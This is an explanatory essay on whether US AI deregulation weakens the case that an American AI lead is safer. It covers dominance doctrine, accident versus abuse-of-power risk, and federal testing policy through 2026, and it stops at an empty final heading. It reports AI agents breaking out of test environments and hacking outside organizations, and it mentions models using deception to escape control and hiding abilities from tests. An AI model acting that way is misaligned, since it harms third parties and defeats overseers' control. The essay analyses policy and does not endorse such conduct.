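# Does US AI deregulation undercut the claim that American AI leadership is safer?

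## What is the claim that American AI leadership is safer?

The American-lead claim is that the world faces less risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) if the United States leads in it than if China does. Officials, AI executives and writers use the claim to argue for limiting chip exports to China, building data centers quickly, and sometimes keeping regulation light at home. "Safer" refers to two kinds of risk. Accident risk is the chance of serious harm that nobody in charge intended, including loss of control over an AI system. Abuse-of-power risk is the chance that those who control advanced AI use it to dominate, repress or coerce others.

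Since January 2025 the US government has withdrawn federal AI safety measures, tried to stop the states from passing their own, and described AI as a race for dominance. President Donald Trump said "America is going to win it" in July 2025 at an event titled "Winning the AI Race", which Axios covered in *AI's global race in the dark*. If the claim that American AI leadership is safer rests on American care and restraint, dropping federal safety measures may weaken it.

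### What it means to lead

People usually measure leadership in AI by who has the best frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Others measure it by computing power ("compute"), meaning the specialized chips that train and run those models, or by how widely businesses, governments and foreign customers use a country's AI. Some writers care mainly about who first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

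Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes Claude, divides the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, which it defines as political stability during the economic upheaval. It puts intelligence first. The size of the American lead depends heavily on the front. The lead in compute is enormous. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing power produced by the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4 percent of that of its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic said the lead in models was "at least several months".

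A country can also lead in one area of AI and trail in another. Anthropic fears that China could offset weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster, and by selling cheap AI abroad. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees because he thinks China is weak at adopting AI. In his reply to the paper, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies.

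The AI race also has no agreed finish line. Axios made this point in 2025 by contrasting it with the space race, where everyone knew what a man on the moon would look like. Anthropic, which wants America to stay ahead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a final victory. On this view, a country can lead for a while and then lose its lead.

### Why a lead might last

Some proponents think a lead gained at the right moment could become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine." According to the doctrine, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the pace of progress will depend on their quality, so whoever has the best systems will improve fastest and a small lead will keep growing. The leader would use the same systems for cyberattack, missile defense and new weapons, until it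 could disable its rivals with little loss to itself. Writers on the subject call that position a decisive strategic advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the military half of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the 1991 Gulf War as his analogy. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years would have a similar effect. He thought a lead of months might be enough if AI sped up its own development sharply.

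Ding objects that inventing a technology is different from using it. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also points to a three-person OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". If a team that small needs to reorganize itself around AI, an army will need much longer to do the same.

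The evidence is stronger for the doctrine's claims about invention than for its claims about use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, which is an early stage of the first step in the dominance doctrine. Ding doubts the later steps, which this evidence does not address. But dominance may not require a whole economy or army to adapt. Aschenbrenner's quickest route to it is hacking good enough to shut down an opponent's forces, and a small group with a few systems could attempt that. The disagreement is largely about whether such narrow uses would be enough. If they would not, the claim that an American lead is safer still stands, but there is less at stake and more time to correct mistakes.

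### What its proponents argue

Aschenbrenner prefers an American lead because he thinks a dictator with superintelligence might never fall. Every past dictatorship has depended on people who could refuse to obey, but robotic police and soldiers would not mutiny, and AI surveillance could assess each citizen for dissent. He favors democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants to keep the means of correcting errors. He says his argument does not depend on Americans having better values.

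The following month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the choice more sharply in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench and extend their power, and that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*). Business Today's *AI for all* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he warned that concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation could itself create long-term global risks. That warning applies to the United States as well, though it can be reconciled with the 2024 article, which called for a coalition and wide access.

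Amodei has developed the idea at the greatest length, and his version has changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority to pressure other countries to join, and offer them a share of AI's benefits if they did. At best, this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

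By January 2026, Amodei was writing more about the dangers on his own side. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party came first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centers and AI companies such as his own. He reasoned that because AI tools need few people to operate them, a democratic government could use them to get around safeguards that depend on soldiers and officials refusing unlawful orders. He added that some democracies were already letting those safeguards erode. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that coalition members be required to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it. It also called for the United States to require outside testing of powerful models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

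Amodei, who makes the fullest version of the American-lead claim, thinks current American policy is inadequate. In January 2026 he complained that US policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and judicious regulation, though by June he had welcomed an executive order as a small step toward a larger government role. He and Altman also run companies that stand to gain from policies that speed American AI and hold back Chinese competitors, and Axios observed that the "beat China" message came largely from inside the industry. Their interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to examine each part of it.

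### The argument step by step

Stripped of rhetoric, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Either the United States or China will lead in the most advanced AI, for long enough to matter.
2. The institutions of the leading country shape how that AI is built and used.
3. American institutions are more careful in building AI, or more restrained in using power, than Chinese ones.
4. So an American lead is safer than a Chinese one.

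Premise 1 has some support, since only these two countries have well-funded laboratories near the frontier. But Ding calls the two-way choice false, partly because the two industries are entangled. For example, the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Ding also doubts premise 2. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy around the world, and he thinks the belief that Chinese AI will spread repression makes the same mistake in reverse.

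The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the "or" in it matters because a country could have careful engineers and a ruthless government, or the reverse. Anthropic supports the claim about care by pointing to thinner safety testing at Chinese laboratories. Proponents support the claim about restraint by appealing to the division of power. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner as trusting the United States because its checks and balances have held for over 200 years. *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), a blog post on keeping AI's power dispersed, also credits that system with America's survival, since its presidents have not "all been saints or geniuses".

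*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, criticizes Amodei for asking whether a country is autocratic instead of whether it is aggressive, because autocracy is an internal matter and aggression is what threatens others. This is a fair criticism of any version of the claim that infers foreign conduct from domestic institutions alone. It applies less to Amodei's worry about people living under an AI-enabled autocracy, who he says would suffer most and might never be able to remove it.

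Deregulation bears on premise 3. It doesn't directly affect premise 1, though its defenders think it helps America lead. It also changes what premise 2 refers to, because if the federal government declines to set rules, the "institutions" that shape American AI are mostly companies, states and courts.

### How deregulation could weaken it

Even if no company changes its conduct, repealing a safety rule might be evidence of what American leaders care about and how they would behave if they had more powerful AI. But it shows less than it seems to, because people who take the dangers seriously can still oppose a particular rule. Amodei, for example, thought in 2023 and 2024 that early legislation could easily impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks. The reasons officials give for a repeal, and what they replace the rule with, are better evidence than the repeal itself.

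Deregulation might also lead companies to develop AI less carefully. That would happen only if the old rule made developers do something they would not otherwise have done, and nothing else now makes them do it. State law, customers, insurers or a company's own policies could still require it. This would mainly affect the risk of accidents.

Deregulation might instead remove a check on power, in which case its effect depends on what is removed. A federal rule restrains AI companies, so repealing it leaves them freer. But a president could use a federal power to block models against companies he dislikes, which is why Amodei wants his own proposal to include protections against political favoritism. Stopping the states from legislating takes authority away from governments that can act when the federal government will not. Someone worried about abuse of power could therefore regret the loss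 of state laws more than the loss of a federal one.

None of these routes settles the matter unless we also consider China, because the claim is comparative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent under an American lead and 20 percent under a Chinese one. If deregulation raises the American figure to 15 percent, the advantage is halved, but an American lead is still safer. Deregulation overturns the claim only if it closes the whole gap. The gap may also differ between the two dangers, so the same policy could overturn the claim for accidents but not for abuse of power.

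### Leading and racing

A sound argument for an American lead does not by itself justify racing to get one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, counts an actor as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The case for racing, as they reconstruct it, assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They argue that a country can accept all four assumptions and still do badly by racing, because haste raises the risks for the winner too.

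Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that the United States has a 60 percent chance of leading if it doesn't race. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 10 plus 0.4 × 20, or 14 percent. Now suppose racing raises America's chance of leading to 80 percent, but haste adds 8 percentage points of risk whoever leads. The total becomes 0.8 × 18 plus 0.2 × 28, or 20 percent. Racing is therefore a mistake in this example, even though an American lead is safer than a Chinese one in both cases. If haste added little enough risk, or the gap in risk between the two countries were large enough, racing would lower the overall risk instead.

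The main proponents know about this problem, and argue that a big enough lead would give developers time for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote about using part of a lead for safety work, and thought that having a lead of two years rather than two months could be decisive. Amodei wants democracies to use their lead to build AI more carefully. He would gain that lead chiefly by denying China chips, and would meanwhile put American companies under common rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide racing into slowing the rival and freeing one's own developers from restraint. Amodei accepts the first part but rejects the second, which includes deregulation.

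People disagree about whether that division can hold. Amodei concedes that taking time over safety is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it contrary to American security interests whatever one's geopolitical preferences. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily produce safer outcomes, and warns that tighter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, which Anthropic says it also wants to do.

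## Does "safer" mean fewer accidents or less abuse of power?

The claim that American AI leadership is safer relies on both care in building AI, which mainly lowers the risk of accidents, and restraint in using power, which mainly lowers the risk of abuse.

### Accidents, abuse and a mixture of both

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organizations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. Neither company intended the attacks, so they were accidents.

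Abuse of power differs from an accident because the AI does what those in charge want. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing formalized new rules for chatbots in November 2025. The rules require developers to filter politically sensitive content out of the training data, and chatbots must pass an ideological test before release. A chatbot that fully complies with these rules helps the Communist Party control what people read.

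Researchers more often contrast accidents with misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically. Abuse of power is narrower than misuse because it covers only those who control advanced AI. A criminal who tricks a company's chatbot into writing malware misuses the chatbot but does not control it. The company did not intend the harm and might have prevented it with better safeguards, so this case belongs with accidents.

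In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. Several people replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. One of them, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. The word is useful as long as it means only that those in charge did not want the harm, even if they were negligent. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, counted it as an accident if someone tries to become a dictator with AI but cannot control it, because what people want from an AI doesn't matter if they can't get it.

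A missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 involved both dangers. The US military hit the elementary school in Minab while attacking a neighboring base that had once included the building. The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data. A UN mission put the death toll at 157 and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

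AI's role in the school strike is still unclear. The Pentagon's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven, cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, unnamed sources blamed people, not the software. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staffing cuts among the causes. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

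If the preliminary finding is right, the strike on the school was an accident, but the people in charge had chosen to use lethal force. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Ignoring such warnings before bombing a foreign town is a failure of restraint as well as of care. Better data might have prevented the mistake, but commanders might also have prevented it if they had expected to be held accountable for skipping a check.

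A country that prevents AI accidents can still use AI to abuse power. Preventing accidents may even make abuse easier, because a ruler can repress people with AI only if it obeys, and solving the problem of control makes it obey more reliably. Checks on political power, meanwhile, do little to contain a badly built system. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in a country with independent courts and contested elections, and the escapes still happened there.

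### Would a repressive government be more careful?

Proponents of an American lead usually assume that China is worse on both accidents and abuse of power. Some skeptics argue that China might do better on accidents because the Communist Party tolerates no rivals and so would not tolerate a superintelligence outside its control. On this view, the more controlling you think the Party is, the more reason you have to trust it to keep its AI under control.

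The argument draws on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview with Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders. Shih pointed to remarks that Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expects to oversee any large Chinese AI effort, made at Davos that January. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, reports that Ding compared AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver who doubts the brakes will not feel safe stepping on the gas. He also said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition".

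Shih told Patel that the Party fears someone, including someone inside the Party, using AI to usurp its power, and so considers the ability to stop AI as important as the AI itself. He expects the Party to place people with the authority to stop the AI in every government agency and company that uses advanced systems. He is "all but certain" that somebody at the headquarters of the Chinese developer DeepSeek can already shut down its AI, because every major internet company in China has a team with that kind of power.

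Skeptics of the claim that American leadership is safer add that Beijing has put other goals ahead of speed. To favor Chinese chipmakers, it turned down Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, and it has publicized court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* also suggests that the Party's instincts for control and caution could hold back its AI ambitions.

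But the Party may be worried about the wrong danger. When Patel asked what would make someone shut AI down, Shih's example was AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, faster than censors could contain it. Censors are trained to notice such material, but they would be much less likely to notice a system quietly escaping its developers' control. The same staff and switches might still help then, but only if somebody recognized the emergency.

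China's leaders fear losing control, but they also have ambitions for AI. Shih agreed that the first reaction to DeepSeek's success was "very enthusiastic". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that China's leaders had responded with new confidence and encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. A government that mainly feared losing control would probably not have started with critical infrastructure.

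The most serious objection is that officials in closed systems hide bad news. A Chinese engineer who sees a dangerous fault risks punishment for going public, so must report it privately to superiors. Those superiors are under pressure to catch up with America, and may choose a superficial fix to avoid a reputation for causing trouble. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* cites China's stifling of inquiries into COVID-19 as grounds for concern, and quotes the security scholars Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley on "Beijing's crisis mismanagement".

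The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are easier targets than democratic leaders for an AI seeking power. In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. A dictator faces no such opposition, and an AI that controlled his information could make him its puppet. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a guide to Harari's book, quotes his description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

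The Party therefore has a strong motive to keep control of AI but a poor system for finding out when it is losing control. This is a good reason not to assume that China is worse at preventing accidents, but only weak evidence that it is better. The actions of Chinese developers and regulators are better evidence than the Party's motives.

Greater care about accidents would not resolve the worry about abuse either. Some critics of the argument say the Party could use obedient AI to enforce loyalty more thoroughly than human officials can. Others say that whoever governs the United States when controllable AI arrives could also use it to stay in power, since presidents, like Party leaders, reach office partly because they want power. Defenders of America respond that its governments change often, so the country should not be judged by one administration. The strength of this defense depends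 on whether American checks on power still work.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two dangers combine. They are an illustration and not an estimate. Let *a* be the probability that the leading country causes a catastrophic accident with AI. Let *b* be the probability that, if no such accident happens, the people in control abuse their power catastrophically. The outcome is good only if there is neither an accident nor abuse, so its probability is:

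(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Accidents come first for Bensinger's reason: people who have lost control of an AI cannot use it to dominate anyone.

Suppose the risk of an accident, *a*, is 0.2 in both countries, and the risk of abuse of power, *b*, is 0.2 in the United States and 0.5 in China. The chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, under an American lead and 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, under a Chinese one. The American advantage comes entirely from the lower risk of abuse. To reverse the ranking, deregulation would have to push American accident risk above 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.40.

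Now suppose American restraint has weakened and *b* is 0.4. The chance of a good outcome under an American lead falls to 0.48, and an American accident risk above one third would reverse the ranking. The table shows how the margin shrinks while the Chinese figures stay the same.

| American abuse risk (*b*) | Chance of a good outcome if American *a* is 0.2 | American accident risk at which the countries tie |
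|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

As American restraint weakens, a smaller increase in accident risk is enough to overturn the claim that an American lead is safer. Two people could agree on how much deregulation raises accident risk and still disagree about whether it defeats the claim, because one trusts American courts and elections more. Deregulation could also raise both risks. If it raised American *a* from 0.2 to 0.3 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of a good outcome would drop from 0.64 to 0.42, almost level with China's.

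In this example, the argument from the Party's fear can succeed only if America has also become less restrained or less careful. Even if fear eliminated accidents in China, China's chance of a good outcome would rise only to 0.5, still below America's 0.64. If American *b* were 0.4, however, China would come out ahead by cutting its accident risk below 0.04.

### Where the example could mislead

The formula treats an accident and an abuse of power as equally bad. Some people think an accident would be worse, since it could kill everyone, while a dictatorship might eventually fall. We can account for this by comparing each country's expected loss, which is *a* times the loss from an accident plus (1 − *a*) × *b* times the loss from abuse. With the original numbers, counting an accident as twice as bad as abuse lowers the American accident risk needed for a tie from one half to one third. If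 abuse is instead twice as bad, the two countries tie only if an American accident is certain. Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictatorship that never falls would justify that second weighting. People may also weigh abuse by how likely they are to suffer it, and a citizen of an American ally has less to fear from American power than an Iranian does.

The same decision can easily affect both *a* and *b*, so they are not independent. Multiplying them is still legitimate, because *b* already assumes that no accident has happened. If the accounts of the Minab strike are right, haste and staff cuts weakened both the checks on error and the protection of civilians. Other decisions reduce one risk and increase the other. A government that took over its AI companies to prevent accidents might succeed, but it would then have more power to abuse. The officials Shih expects Beijing to place in Chinese companies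 could stop a runaway system, but they could also stop a critic of the Party from using the companies' AI.

The example's least realistic assumption is that a country's accident risk does not depend on who else is racing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Governments face similar pressure. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, said he thought America would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed".

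If American deregulation led Chinese developers to hurry as well, *a* would rise in both countries, and comparing the two would miss much of the harm. The formula also leaves out accidents in the trailing country. A developer there that skimped on safety to catch up could lose control of a system that harms everyone.

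## What has the federal government removed, kept and added since 2025?

The federal government no longer requires frontier developers to report on their training runs or safety tests. It still tests frontier models when companies agree, and it can still intervene by order. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models, in an order that the public cannot read.

### What Biden's order required

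*Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building or planning to build "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or using deception to escape human control.

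Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who held each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copied them could run) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

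At first, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the reports would have covered roughly the sites that could train a reportable model within that time.

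The reporting rule required a company whose model did badly in a test to disclose the result and describe its response, but did not stop it from releasing the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run few of these tests had little to report.

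The reports were compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. They went to the government, but the public had no right to see them.

### What Trump revoked

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to make the reports required under Biden's order quarterly, but it had not finished the rule. Congress had never written the reporting requirement into law, so Trump could end it by executive order.

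The government mainly lost information. The old rule mattered most when a developer found something alarming in its own tests and preferred to keep quiet, and much less for companies that publish their results anyway. Biden's order did not create a power to block releases. Losing the rule probably raises accident risk somewhat, but less than losing such a power would have.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain "global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, drop whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. It put no new duties on companies.

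### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The government kept its main testing body, the AI Safety Institute, under another name. The Commerce Department had set up the institute within NIST in late 2023. In 2024, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not make the testing public or include every frontier developer.

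In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said national security had too often been used as a pretext for regulation. CAISI kept the institute's role of testing models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also began assessing foreign systems, and that September it published an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek. An OpenAI policy blueprint lists frontier developers' partnerships with CAISI among the building blocks of a national safety framework.

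Dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name showed what the administration wanted to emphasize, but the institute could not compel developers to cooperate under either name. The larger change was that, after January 2025, developers no longer had to send their test results to the federal government. Biden's order had required them to report those results to the Commerce Department even if they refused to work with the institute.

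### The safety work in the Action Plan

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of it was about speeding up innovation, building data centers and selling American AI abroad, but it also included several safety measures. It called for a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to trick. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also kept a biosecurity idea from Biden's order, that federally funded scientists should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen their orders.

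Other parts of the plan narrowed what the government counts as a risk. For example, the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. A separate order, signed the same day, limited agencies to buying language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Companies that did not sell to the federal government did not have to meet that standard.

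AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government, not the private sector. The plan's funding for research on controlling advanced AI is good evidence that the administration saw some danger in the technology. But the plan did not restore the government's right to see companies' test results.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

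### Trump cancels one testing order and signs another

In May 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group that could oversee testing of powerful models before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) gives the response of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute called Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call because of the damage such a model could do to the internet and the economy. Anthony Aguirre of the institute saw the White House's move as recognition that big technology companies "cannot self-regulate".

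On May 21, Trump canceled a signing ceremony with technology executives because he disliked the text of the order. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else. He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

It is unclear how much the order changed in between. TechTarget (2026) relays reports that the earlier version gave the government 90 days with a model before release, compared with 30 in the final order. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. If that draft was the version Trump turned down, his objection changed little except, perhaps, the length of the window. A cut from 90 days to 30 would still be a substantial concession to industry, because testers would lose two thirds of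 their time.

### How the 2026 testing framework works

The order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
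2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to give organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure early access, so that they can strengthen their defenses.

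The process includes no decision on whether the model may go on sale, and the order bars using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also sets no minimum testing period, so a company could give the government a single day and still be within its terms. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may itself be well before public release. Some news reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, mistakenly described them as the 30 days before public release.

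The testing covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the reports Biden required also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. The escapes of summer 2026 show why the difference matters. A test of hacking skill could reveal that a model can break out of a company's test environment, but not necessarily whether it would try to without being asked.

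The new process also moves authority from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency. Under the order, the NSA decides which models to cover, and NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards body, and classified tests are harder for developers to train their models to pass. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, with the agencies keeping the final say. This would take time, though the centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts.

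Another weakness is that the order relies on existing budgets. It created a clearinghouse for sharing and fixing the software flaws that AI finds, but the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On June 5, Trump followed the order with a memorandum directing national security agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced AI models and to make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The second instruction is a safety requirement, but it applies to what the government uses, not to what companies build.

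### The order that did stop a model

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, Anthropic announced that his administration had told it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish this order, which Anthropic described as an export-control directive based on national security powers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

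Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had just denied creating. "Regime" is a strong word for one letter to one company, since a licensing system would tell developers in advance what they had to do. Still, the episode shows that the federal government can take a frontier model off the market within days. The testing framework gives the government no power to block a model, but other laws still let it intervene.

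The directive is therefore evidence against the idea that Washington would let companies release anything. It is less reassuring about the risk of abuse of power, because officials used a strong power against a single company without publishing their reasons. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the head of that company, Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman". Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic had repeatedly warned about, are a plausible and sufficient reason for the order. But without the order's text, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the decision was cautious or vindictive.

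### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The testing framework was due by August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

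Pressure to publish the framework grew over the following weeks. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, which feared that the administration could use a secret testing system to hide corruption or manipulation of AI models. A coalition of groups from the left and the right also asked for the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complained that the secrecy hurt competition because large companies had seen the framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out.

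CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to hide its abilities, and an enemy could learn what the NSA worries about. But it could still publish how long reviews last, which companies take part and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

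### "Super Intelligence" and the September accord

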